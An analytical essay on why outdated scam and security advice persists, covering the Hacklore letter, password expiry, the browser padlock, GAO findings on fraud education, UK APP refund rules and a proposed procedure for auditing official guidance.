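Several participants wanted different messages for different groups of users, which would not have made the advice fit people's devices. They agreed when the chairperson pointed this out, but still gave the tailored messages as a reason to keep giving the advice. They also expected European law to make manufacturers improve the devices, partly through rules due to take effect in 2027.

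Organizations kept giving security advice for reasons that had more to do with their own positions than with results. One official said that politicians who supported such campaigns expected them to continue. Public bodies said the law required them to disclose risks and offer general advice. Company representatives had no such legal duty but felt morally obliged to inform consumers. Van Harten and colleagues conclude that organizations face significant penalties for giving no advice, but none for giving advice that doesn't work.

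The participants also considered the benefits of the advice but not its drawbacks. One official thought the campaign would be worthwhile even if its advice applied to only 20% of devices. The manufacturer's representative asked whether helping three people, or even one, might be enough. Neither considered the time that everyone else would spend looking for settings that didn't exist. The organizers tracked visits to the website (about a million a year), how easy it was to use and how safe people felt online, but they had never tested whether people could follow the advice.

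The organizers' defense of the campaign had some merit. One regulator asked what the alternative was, and installing updates is a good idea on any device that allows it. The workshop was small, and some of its hosts had helped write the research that criticized the advice, which may have made participants more defensive. The workshop shows how these participants justified the campaign, but not whether the campaign did more harm than good.

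A later experiment suggests that organizers may hear few complaints because people wrongly think they have followed the advice, or blame themselves when they struggle. Van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026), in *Am I Just Dumb?*, asked 28 people to follow official advice on bestselling devices. In 50 of 84 attempts to change a default password, people reached the password for an online account instead of the one the advice meant, and in 49 of those 50 they concluded that they had followed the advice. Nobody concluded that a setting didn't apply, although the researchers had warned them that some might not. People tended to blame themselves for any difficulty.

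### How far this applies to scam advice

The Dutch workshop did not cover scams, but publishers of scam advice probably face similar incentives. If a bank deletes its advice to look for spelling mistakes and a customer then loses money to a badly spelled email, the customer can blame the bank for deleting it. If the bank keeps the advice and a customer trusts a scam email with no mistakes, the customer will probably blame the criminal or themselves. Keeping the advice is therefore safer for the bank, even if deleting it would save customers more money.

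People also have more trouble noticing when scam advice fails. The owner of a smart camera may at least realize that a setting mentioned in the advice is missing. But anyone can check an email for typos, so that advice always seems usable, and a victim may never connect the loss with having relied on it.

In other ways, scam advice should be easier to fix. A publisher can delete a line without ending a campaign, and the FTC and NCSC have both revised their advice over the years. Some publishers also have money at stake. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to reimburse customers up to £85,000 when criminals trick them into making a bank transfer, so a bank that gives bad advice may bear part of the loss. But a bank can refuse to pay if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring its warnings, so it also has a reason to publish many warnings.

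Shared responsibility also keeps outdated advice in circulation. Schneier on Security's *Usable Security at Luxury Hotels* (2026) discusses criminals who got into a hotel's reservations inbox through a fake booking request. The hotel's owner, its operator and the brand each handled part of its security, which left nobody accountable and made it convenient to blame the staff. Telling staff not to click on links could not have worked, because their job was to answer strangers' emails. Banks, police and regulators similarly share responsibility for scam advice, and they can always blame a victim who missed a warning sign on their list.

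### Who pays for the advice

Herley argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that security advice creates an externality, a burden that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. Those who publish the advice decide how many precautions to recommend, but the public has to find the time for them. Many precautions take more time than they are worth, so people who ignore them may be making a sensible choice.

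Herley gives the example of an attack that affects 1% of people a year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up. The average loss is six minutes per person a year. A precaution that takes each person more than about one second a day therefore wastes more time than it saves, even if it stops every attack.

Scams also take money, which justifies spending more time on precautions, but not much more. Suppose that 1% of people lose £500 a year to email scams, and that everyone's time is worth £12 an hour. The average loss is £5 per person per year, equivalent to 25 minutes. Checking fifty emails a day for mistakes, at two extra seconds each, takes about ten hours a year. Phoning before paying anyone new might take four minutes, five times a year, or 20 minutes. Advice to follow a procedure takes less time in this example because people follow it only when there is money to lose.

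The argument is weaker against spelling advice if readers notice mistakes without extra effort, as fluent readers usually do. For them the main harm is false reassurance, which Herley's example leaves out. This harm is also an externality, since the reader loses the money and the publisher usually doesn't. Averages can also mislead, because a retired couple with £200,000 in one account have good reason to spend more time on precautions than a student with £200.

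### Why warnings are hard to withdraw

Herley's *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) offers another explanation for long lists of precautions. Suppose an expert claims that people must check every email for mistakes to be safe. To refute this, a critic would have to find someone who doesn't check and is safe anyway. But the critic can only find people who have not lost money so far, and the expert can reply that they have been lucky. The list keeps growing because new attacks can justify adding precautions, while no observation can show that an existing one is unnecessary.

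In a Privacy Guides forum post, *The Letter*, the writer objects to dropping the advice to turn off Bluetooth because a lack of attacks so far "doesn't mean there couldn't be". That is true, but it would still be true after another twenty years without attacks, so the same argument could keep the advice in circulation indefinitely.

Herley's argument applies to scam advice only if experts claim that a check is necessary. Experts could make claims that are easier to test, such as that people make better decisions after reading a tip. Kubilay and colleagues tested this in Kenya. Publishers rarely run such tests, although scam advice can be tested this way.

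The argument also implies that reassuring signs should be easier to withdraw than warning signs. One scam email with the right name and account digits would disprove Lloyds Bank's claim that these details show an email is genuine. But a flawless scam email doesn't disprove the claim that mistakes suggest a scam, so a publisher can keep that warning no matter how many flawless scams appear.

### Regular password changes

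For years, organizations made people change their passwords every month or every three months, so that a stolen password would soon stop working. In June 2017 NIST, the US standards body, advised organizations to stop requiring regular changes and to require a change only after evidence of a breach. Its 2025 revision turned the advice against regular changes into a requirement, replacing "should not" with "shall not".

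NIST changed its advice because people who have to keep changing their passwords tend to choose weaker ones or make small, predictable changes, such as replacing a 1 with a 2. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), Zhang, Monrose and Reiter had already used old passwords from a university to work out the next password for about 41% of accounts within seconds.

Showing that regular password changes did harm was enough, without proving that they were unnecessary, which by Herley's argument would have been impossible. Similarly, evidence that advice to look for spelling mistakes causes false reassurance could be a stronger reason to withdraw it than evidence that few scams contain typos. So far the evidence of false reassurance is thin, and the Kenyan experiment points the other way.

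The advice to change passwords regularly persisted for years after NIST decided against it. In 2018, Schneier on Security's *Bad Consumer Security Advice* criticized a list of tips that recommended a change every six months, responding "a thousand times no". Some experts in the evaluation of 374 pieces of advice still considered it harmful not to change passwords. In November 2025, more than eight years after NIST's decision, security professionals were still campaigning against the old advice.

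Conflicting standards may have helped keep the advice to change passwords regularly in circulation. When Neil and colleagues conducted their interviews, the payment card industry's security standard still required staff who handled card data to change their passwords every 90 days. Eight of the 21 writers consulted that standard, and nine consulted NIST's publications. A careful writer could therefore have found the old advice in an authoritative source.

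### The browser padlock

A padlock in a browser's address bar meant that the connection to a website was encrypted, so others on the network couldn't read what the user typed. It didn't show that the website was honest, but for some years few phishing sites had one. The security company PhishLabs found padlocks on fewer than 5% of phishing sites at the end of 2016 and on 49% in the third quarter of 2018. If 90% of genuine sites had a padlock throughout, they went from being more than 18 times as likely as phishing sites to have one to about 1.8 times as likely. In under two years, the padlock went from strong evidence that a site was genuine to weak evidence.

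The FBI warned the public in June 2019 not to trust a website just because it had a padlock. In September 2023 Google replaced the padlock in its Chrome browser with a neutral settings icon. Google explained that nearly all phishing sites now used encryption, and that only 11% of participants in its 2021 study understood what the padlock meant.

Some official advice was slower to change. A 2022 CISA tip sheet tells readers to hover over links "to verify authenticity" and then to make sure that web addresses begin with "https", which indicates the same encryption as the padlock. The sheet correctly explains that the "s" stands for encryption, but readers could easily conclude that it also helps show whether a site is authentic. The FBI had warned against that conclusion three years earlier.

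Google removed the padlock from Chrome with a software update, which also reached people who never read security advice. Nobody can remove correct spelling or a familiar voice that way, so publishers have to revise the advice about those signs one page at a time.

### The hacklore letter

On November 24, 2025, more than 80 security professionals used Hacklore's *An Open Letter* to call on publishers to retire six pieces of advice. The signatories include former heads of CISA and Britain's NCSC. According to CyberScoop's *This campaign aims to tackle persistent security myths*, Bob Lord, a former adviser at CISA, organized the campaign and named it "hacklore", from "hacking" and "folklore".

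| Advice to retire | Reason for retiring it |
|---|---|
| Avoid public Wi-Fi | Encryption protects most traffic, and large-scale attacks are very rare |
| Never scan QR codes | There is no evidence of widespread crime from scanning itself; the danger is the scam that may follow |
| Never charge devices from public USB ports | There are no verified cases of attacks on everyday users |
| Turn off Bluetooth and NFC, the short-range link used for contactless payments | Attacks are extremely rare and usually need special equipment |
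| Clear cookies regularly | It doesn't meaningfully improve security or stop modern tracking |
| Change passwords regularly | There is no evidence that it reduces crime, and it often leads to weaker passwords |

None of these six pieces of advice is about judging whether a message is genuine, so AI has not undermined them in the way it has undermined advice about spelling, names and voices. The advice about QR codes comes closest, since AI could help a criminal build a convincing website for a code to open. But the old advice was to avoid the codes altogether, not to judge the website.

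Lord left scams out of Hacklore on purpose. According to the January 2026 newsletter, the project covers account and device security, and financial scams are outside its current focus. At launch, the website's goals included helping people with "recognizing social engineering", which means spotting attempts to manipulate them. By April 2026 the home page no longer mentioned this and listed using a password manager instead. After a reader suggested adding myths about AI, other subscribers were asked for their views in the newsletter.

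The letter's main argument is that most of the six warnings concern attacks that hardly ever happen to ordinary people. That argument would not work against spelling advice, because scams are common. A case against checking for typos needs evidence about the scam messages themselves.

Critics have mostly objected on privacy grounds. Low Entropy's *The Hacklore Letter and Privacy* agrees that the advice about Wi-Fi, USB ports, Bluetooth and passwords is bad today, but defends some caution about cookies and QR codes. If several restaurants use the same company for their online menus, for example, that company can record where a customer eats and how much they spend. This is a reasonable objection to dropping the advice entirely, though the advice was meant to prevent a different risk.

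The Hacklore Newsletter's *Launching the Hacklore Project!* (2025) reports that Lord met less resistance than expected and that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had taken down its page on malicious USB ports. But another FCC page, updated the day after the letter appeared, advised travelers to test public Wi-Fi by entering the wrong password. The newsletter's *Hacklore, the Valentine's Day Edition* (2026) found that the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organization, was still warning people about public Wi-Fi and USB ports. The newsletter argues that such advice survives because it suits almost everyone involved. Van Harten and colleagues concluded much the same about the Dutch campaign.

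Companies can profit from old warnings too. The Hacklore Newsletter (2026) advises reporters to be cautious about security vendors, because their business depends on fear and this makes them reluctant to admit that a danger has passed. The same issue mocks a charging cable that blocks data to prevent "juice jacking", the theft of data through a public USB port. The cable's marketing cites growing demand for such protection, although the letter's signatories know of no verified case of juice jacking affecting an ordinary user.

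## How an audit of public advice would work, and who should carry it out

A guidance audit is a systematic test of whether published advice still helps the people who follow it. *How to spot a phishing email*, a page from the UK government's Stop! Think Fraud campaign, is a good one to audit because its writers have already taken AI into account. In August 2026, the page warned that AI was making fake emails more convincing, then gave readers seven signs to look for.

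### Seven signs on one page

An auditor needs to know how common each warning sign is in scams and in genuine email, how easily a criminal can avoid it, and what readers conclude when they don't see it. The table gives provisional answers. "Count needed" marks signs that someone would have to count in current British email before reaching a verdict.

| Sign | Scams and genuine email | Cost of avoiding it | What readers may conclude if it is absent | Verdict |
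|---|---|---|---|---|
| A time-limited offer or pressure to click now | Occurs in both; count needed | Free, but pressure may bring in victims | There's no rush, so it's safe | Reword |
| The reader's name is missing | Very rare in email from banks that promise to use it; count needed for other senders | Almost nothing | They know who I am | Reword |
| Spelling and grammar mistakes | Probably becoming rarer in scams; count needed for both | Almost nothing | A professional wrote this | Reword |
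| Design that doesn't feel quite right | Count needed, but "feel" is hard to count | Almost nothing, by copying a real email | It looks like my bank | Remove |
| An unusual email address | Should be rare in email from large companies; count needed for scams | Low if the criminal can forge an address, higher if they must break into an account | It's their address, so it's them | Reword |
| Encouragement to click an unknown link | Common in both; count needed | Moderate, since the scam needs another way to work | There's nothing to click, so it's safe | Keep the instruction that comes with it |
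| A request for personal data | Hard to avoid in scams that need data; count needed for genuine email | High | They aren't after my details | Reword to include money |

A missing name, a spelling mistake or a strange address can still expose a careless scam, so an auditor should keep those lines but add a warning that a message without these flaws may also be a scam. The page explains a missing name with "perhaps they don't really know who you are", which encourages readers to think that anyone who uses their name does know them. It also says that phishing emails are more sophisticated than they used to be, from which readers can learn that mistakes are rarer, but not that correct spelling doesn't show an email is genuine. The advice to check whether the sender's address matches the company's leaves out that criminals can forge a matching address or, like the one who wrote to Jean, break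 into a real account.

Only the line about design should be deleted. It doesn't explain what to look for, and anyone who thinks an email looks wrong is already suspicious of it.

Deadlines are still common in scams, but real shops hold short sales and real bills have due dates. A deadline is therefore more useful as a reason to slow down than as a test of whether an email is genuine.

The line about links is the most useful of the seven because it gives readers something to do, which is to visit the organization's website directly. The page recommends this only to readers who are "not sure", and the rewrite should drop that condition.

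The list's biggest gap is requests for money, although the page opens by explaining that phishing can make people "part with money". The email from Jean's "nephew" passes all seven checks. Further down, the page advises readers to contact the sender through details they know are correct, which would have saved Jean £640. But that advice begins "If you've seen something that doesn't feel right", and Jean has noticed nothing wrong with the email.

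### Finding a number through a search engine

The page suggests finding contact details you know are correct on a utility bill, through a search engine, on the back of a bank card, or, for banks, by calling 159. A search engine doesn't belong on this list, because criminals plant fake numbers in search results.

Simply deleting the suggestion would leave some readers stuck. The page also covers emails from holiday companies and fashion brands that the reader has never bought from, and those readers have no bill or card to look at. Most would probably search anyway, with no advice on how to do it safely. A search should therefore be the last resort, with instructions. A revised page might read:

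> If an email asks for money, a password or personal details, check with the sender before you do anything, even if the email looks genuine. Don't reply, and don't use the links or phone numbers in it. Phone people you know on the number you already have. For a company, use the number on a bill or your bank card, or call 159 for your bank. If you have to search online, ignore ads and AI summaries and get the number from the company's own website. A scam email can have perfect spelling, use your name and come from a real address. If an email from a large company contains mistakes or comes from a strange address, don't trust it.

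Under this version, Jean would phone Tom because the email asks for money, whether or not she suspects anything. The wording is untested, and readers might ignore it as often as they ignore the current page. A reader who searches online could still open a fake copy of the company's website.

### Earlier reviews of guidance

*Analysis of publicly available anti-phishing webpages* (Mossano, Vaniea and colleagues, 2020) examined 94 pages from banks, internet providers, universities and public bodies in Europe and the United States, recording which signs each page recommended checking and whether any page warned that a sign had become unreliable.

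| Advice | Pages that gave it | Pages that warned it was unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Look for poor grammar | 43 | 5 |
| Look for an unusual sender address | 38 | 0 |
| Check that the web address begins with "https" | 22 | 2 |
| Check for a padlock | 17 | 1 |

Some pages contradicted one another. The Spanish bank CaixaBank told readers that spelling mistakes could reveal a fake, while the French national police warned that fraudulent messages were "nowadays written in a perfect French". At least one publisher had therefore noticed before ChatGPT existed that fraudulent messages could be well written. Advice about procedure was fairly common. Fifty-two of the pages, including 12 of the 13 British ones, told readers to contact the organization directly if they were unsure.

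Mossano and colleagues studied the content of the pages but not how readers used it. They propose that a central agency, such as CISA or its EU counterpart ENISA, publish a single template for other websites. When the advice changed, each website would only have to check that it had the latest version. This would remove the contradictions, but a mistake in the template would spread to every site that used it. A shared template would therefore need more careful auditing than an ordinary page, even if it came from CISA, whose own pages have contradicted one another on spelling.

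In *Bridging the Protection Gap*, Herrera, Van Sickle and Podhradsky (2024) looked at whether existing guidance would protect older adults from scams that use AI. They broke down 84 known scams into their parts, considered how AI could improve each part, and then wrote two hypothetical cases.

In one example, a widow named Janet falls in love online with "Sam", whom a scammer has created with AI. When he asks for money, she becomes suspicious, so she follows common advice and runs a reverse image search to see whether his photos appear elsewhere under another name. She finds nothing, because the scammer generated the pictures just for her. Her friends urge caution but agree that the pictures look authentic, and she sends the money.

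Herrera and colleagues invented the case, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens, but the problem with reverse image search doesn't depend on it. The search can expose a stolen photo, but a newly generated picture has no earlier copy to find. It used to catch scammers who didn't bother to find an obscure photo, and it now falsely reassures people about scammers who use an image generator.

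In the other case, a retired man named William sees a pop-up warning about a virus, calls the number on it and pays an AI "technician" for a service plan. The FBI and AARP already tell people never to call such numbers, advice that would have protected William if he had known it. An audit of the wording alone would have found nothing wrong, so auditors also need to check whether advice reaches people. Herrera and colleagues doubt that more training is enough for older adults who live alone or have memory problems, and recommend a 24-hour call center where trained staff could look at a suspicious situation.

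### What American agencies measure

In *Consumer Protection* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at whether public education about scams works. It questioned 13 agencies and focused on the three that teach the general public: the FTC, the FBI and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

All three agencies count their activities and track attendance or page views. The FTC, for example, reported more than 600 outreach events in 2023. The FTC and the CFPB also survey how satisfied website users are. None of the agencies measures how its education changes what consumers know or do.

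The FBI told GAO's auditors that no method exists for measuring the effect of fraud education, and that it can't monitor people after an event or afford to follow up with them. The FTC said that no agency had found a way to count the fraud that education prevents, and that surveying participants would require approval under a federal paperwork law. GAO accepted that it might be impossible to link education to a drop in the number of victims, but said agencies could still measure knowledge and behavior. For example, they could ask participants six months or a year later whether a scammer had approached them and what they did.

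This would be better than counting attendance, but people can't report a scam they never noticed, and some who lost money may be too ashamed to admit it. A randomized trial avoids both problems because the researchers know which messages are scams. It also answers the FBI's objection, because comparing people who heard a talk in Ohio with people who didn't can show whether the talk worked, which national crime figures can't do. A guide the CFPB wrote with another agency already includes a simpler tool, tests for people to take before and after the course.

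GAO made 16 recommendations, three of them about measuring education. According to GAO, all 16 were still open in July 2026. The FTC had collected more than 200 survey responses about 17 events and reported high satisfaction. The CFPB was waiting to see what the other agencies did. The FBI repeated that it knew of no way to calculate an event's effectiveness.

Progress on coordination has been slow too. GAO told Congress that the agencies had not produced the common definition and national estimate of scams it had recommended (ABA Banking Journal, March 2026). The FBI later paused its work on a national scam strategy to respond to an executive order on cybercrime.

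The three education recommendations cover only in-person events and webinars. The agencies could carry them out in full without testing a web page like Stop! Think Fraud's, even though a web page can reach far more people.

### A procedure for auditing advice

The auditor would start with an inventory of the advice, recording who published each line and when, where it came from, and who has copied it. The inventory has to include printed copies. GAO's staff visited 68 shops that sold gift cards, which scammers often ask for as payment. In one, a sign recommended a fraud brochure, but employees took about half an hour to find the brochures, which were locked in the store's safe and marked for destruction more than two years earlier.

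The next step is to count how often each sign appears in recent scams and in genuine messages. A random sample of 400 of each would show how common a sign is to within about five percentage points. The NCSC has millions of reported scam messages to draw on, but people report crude scams more readily than personalized ones, so the auditor should also ask banks for messages that led to losses. Genuine messages are harder to get, and volunteers and companies would have to donate them.

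These counts describe what criminals do now. To find out what they could easily do next, the auditor should give current AI tools the published checklist, ask for messages that pass it, and record the time and cost. Mossano and colleagues describe an early attempt at this kind of scoring, from 2008, in which researchers rated tips for spotting phishing websites partly by whether criminals could fake the sign each tip relied on and whether the tip worked on its own.

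Then the auditor tests the advice on readers. Expert opinion can't replace this step, because a tip can be accurate and still lead readers to a false conclusion. In the evaluation that approved 89% of 374 pieces of security advice, three experts rated each piece as accurate, useless or harmful, according to slides by Redmiles. Mossano and Volkamer (2025) point out that phishing education usually supplies information without addressing people's existing misunderstandings.

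A trial should randomly assign people to the old page, the new page or no page, then show them a mix of scams and genuine messages. Some of the scams should contain none of the listed signs, to test for false reassurance. The researchers should ask people what they would do as well as what they think, and test them again some weeks later. An experiment in *Phishing User Guidance* (Tarinisaka, 2024) provides a partial model. It compared generic tips with accurate tips tailored to each email, and with a more realistic version of the tailored tips.

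The number of readers needed depends on how small an improvement the auditor wants to detect. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number in each group is roughly:

*n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who fall for a scam after reading the old page and the new page. Detecting a drop from 40% to 30% takes about 350 people per group. Detecting a drop from 40% to 35% takes about 1,470 per group, so two pages could be compared with about 3,000 people, the size of the Indian training trial. Showing each person several messages would reduce the number needed.

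After the trial, each line of advice gets an expiry date. Six months might suit a list of visual flaws in fake videos, and a year might suit advice about spelling. Procedures can last longer but still need review. For example, looking up a phone number online was safer before criminals planted fake ones. The brochures in the safe show that an expiry date is useless unless somebody acts on it. On a website, software can hide an expired line until someone renews it.

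Finally, the publisher notifies everyone who copied the old text. In the earlier example, 164 of 500 copies remained after five years. If half the sites had updated immediately after a notice, only 82 would have remained. A shared template that updates itself would work better, if the auditor had checked it first.

### Who should do it

An auditor needs expertise, independence, the authority to change a page, and money. The ratings in the table are rough judgments.

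| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Authority | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency that published the advice | Knows its readers | Low, since it judges its own work | Full control of its own pages | Competes with other work |
| National cyber agency | Strong on attacks, weaker on how readers behave | Limited, since it publishes advice too | Influential, but usually can't compel others | Public budget |
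| Consumer regulator | Strong on complaints and consumer law | Limited if it also advises the public | Some power over companies, little over other agencies | Public budget or fees from companies |
| Public audit office | Strong on evaluation, less so on scams | High | Can recommend and publicize | Public budget |
| Banks and platforms | Have data on real scams and losses | Low, since they may be liable | Control their own pages and apps | Ample |
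| Academics | Strong on trials | High, depending on who pays | None | Grants that run out |
| Volunteer groups | Varies | Usually high | None beyond publicity | Little |

No candidate has everything the job requires. GAO, for example, had the expertise to see that agencies weren't measuring results and the independence to publish that finding, but it couldn't make them act. Fifteen months later, the agencies had not fully carried out any of its recommendations.

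It would be better to divide the work among several bodies. Academics could run the counts and trials, using data and money from banks that would have no say over the results. The national cyber agency could maintain the template and the list of sites that use it. The public audit office could check every year or two whether publishers had acted on the findings. The government would have to require its own departments to respond by a deadline, because none of these bodies could force them to. Volunteers such as those behind the hacklore letter could keep looking for old copies of advice, since this costs little and official bodies rarely do it.

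Paying outsiders to evaluate one's own work can succeed. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to assess two of its policies, the rules on refunds for scam victims and the publication of banks' fraud figures. The firm's *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) was favorable overall but found little evidence that publishing the figures had changed what banks did.

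### Who pays when official advice fails

Britain's refund rules cover up to £85,000 lost to an authorized push payment (APP) scam, in which criminals trick the victim into sending the money. The victim's bank can recover half of the refund from the receiving bank, and may deduct up to £100 from what it pays the victim.

If Jean sent £640 to a British account, she could therefore expect at least £540 back. Whether she had followed the advice on Stop! Think Fraud would make no difference. The bank can refuse only if it proves fraud or gross negligence, which the regulator interprets as a "significant degree of carelessness". In Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception Guidance* (2023), the standard consists of four requirements. Customers should

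- take account of specific warnings from their bank or the police
- report a scam promptly
- answer reasonable questions about their claim
- agree to a police report.

Banks can't add other requirements, and none of the four can lead to a refusal if the bank has classed the customer as vulnerable.

A warning counts only if it is specific to the customer and the payment, and includes a clear assessment of how likely the payment is to be a scam. Banks can't rely on general warnings on public websites, so the exception for gross negligence gives them less reason to publish long lists of warning signs than it might seem to. Even a customer who ignores a specific warning isn't automatically grossly negligent, because a skilled scammer may have persuaded them to disregard it.

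Banks rejected only 3% of claims for carelessness in the 18 months to March 2026, and victims got back 88% of the money lost in scams that the rules cover (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). Frontier Economics also counts scams that the rules don't cover, so its refund rate is lower, at 65%, up from 54% before the rules. Jean's bank, for example, would owe her nothing under these rules if the "owner" of the apartment gave her a Portuguese account number.

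The EU's new Payment Services Regulation will protect fewer victims of this kind. Banks will have to refund customers in full if a scammer posed as the bank and the customer reported the fraud to the bank and the police, according to William Fry's *PSR PSD3 EU payment services legislation is agreed*. This doesn't cover someone deceived by a scammer posing as their nephew. Victims generally bear the loss in such cases, though Binar's *PSD3 PSR end of PSD2 era* describes an exception for when the bank fails to check properly whether the recipient's name matches the account.

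Clifford Chance expects most of the EU rules to take effect in the first half of 2028, and the rules on name checks six months later (*Impact of PSD3*, 2026). GAO notes that US federal law generally doesn't require banks to refund people who were tricked into making a payment.

None of these rules makes publishers pay for losses their advice causes. If a reader trusts a scam because it passed an official checklist, the bank bears the loss in Britain, and the reader usually bears it in the United States. British banks therefore have a financial interest in the quality of government advice they don't control, which is a good reason to ask them to help pay for auditing it.

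### Would constant revision make people stop listening?

People may lose trust in advice that keeps changing. The revised page above is meant to reduce this risk by separating the procedure, which should rarely change, from the examples of what scammers can fake. If an auditor updated only the examples, someone who had learned to phone before paying could keep doing so.

Leaving old advice unchanged can also damage trust. Mossano and colleagues warn that contradictions between pages, such as the one over spelling, can cause "security fatigue", in which overwhelmed readers decide for themselves which advice to follow. They didn't measure this effect.

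Quietly changing the advice doesn't help people who learned the old version years ago. Telling them that correct spelling doesn't prove a message is genuine means admitting that the earlier advice was incomplete. A trial could compare a page that admits this with one that gives only the new advice, and ask readers of each how much they trust the publisher.

### Would audits cost too much?

Suppose an audit of one page costs £150,000, including a trial with 3,000 people. Frontier Economics estimates that consumers in Britain lost £350 million in 2025 to APP scams over the main domestic payment system. The audit would pay for itself if it prevented £1 in every £2,300 of those losses.

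That comparison is too generous, because many scams start with a phone call or an advertisement, and most victims have probably never read the page. If its readers account for 2% of the losses, or £7 million, the audit has to prevent about 2% of that £7 million. This is plausible for a widely copied page but not for a small charity's leaflet, so small publishers should use a template that somebody else has tested.

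Herrera and colleagues suggest funding a national anti-scam organization with a fixed percentage of the previous year's losses. At 0.1%, the British losses would provide £350,000 a year, enough for two such audits. The budget would grow when scams did, but the organization would lose income whenever it succeeded, which would weaken its incentive to reduce scams.

### Should firms carry the burden instead?

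Some people would rather make companies prevent scams than keep improving advice to the public. Results from the British refund rules support this view. Frontier Economics found that losses to APP scams over the main payment system were about 21% lower after the rules took effect, a fall of £73 million a year. It estimated that the policies cost banks an extra £44 million to £56 million a year. The five firms that had received the most scam money for their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while some of those that had received the least did not improve.

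Every firm came under the rules at once, so there was no comparison group, and the firms with the worst rates might have improved anyway. But interviews with the firms suggest that having to pay refunds led them to strengthen their checks. No trial of public advice has shown a benefit on that scale.

Many firms had warned that refunds would make customers careless, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023). The regulator sees no sign of this in the low share of claims rejected for carelessness, but that share is weak evidence because banks told Frontier Economics that the exception for carelessness was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. A better reason to doubt the warning is that only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the policy existed, and people can't take risks because of a refund they have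 never heard of. In its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), the regulator planned to consult in December 2026 on whether banks need clearer guidance about the standard of caution.

Banks want other companies to share the cost. The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime* reports that some in Britain have called for technology and telecoms firms to contribute to refunds. The EU rules will partly do this by making online platforms that know about fraudulent content and fail to remove it compensate banks that have refunded the victims. A technology industry group quoted in Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation* objects that this favors banks and telecoms companies and will make it easier for fraudsters to continue.

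Moving more of the duty to firms is probably the better way to reduce losses, but it doesn't remove the need for sound advice. The refund rules don't cover APP scams that send money abroad or those that involve cryptocurrency exchanges. Between 2023 and 2025, losses from scams that sent money abroad rose from £21 million to £60 million, and losses from those involving cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. Some of the increase may come from criminals avoiding the stricter checks on domestic payments, though crypto scams were already growing before the rules began. Somebody about to make one of these payments has no guaranteed refund and may have only a web page to help them decide whether to go ahead.
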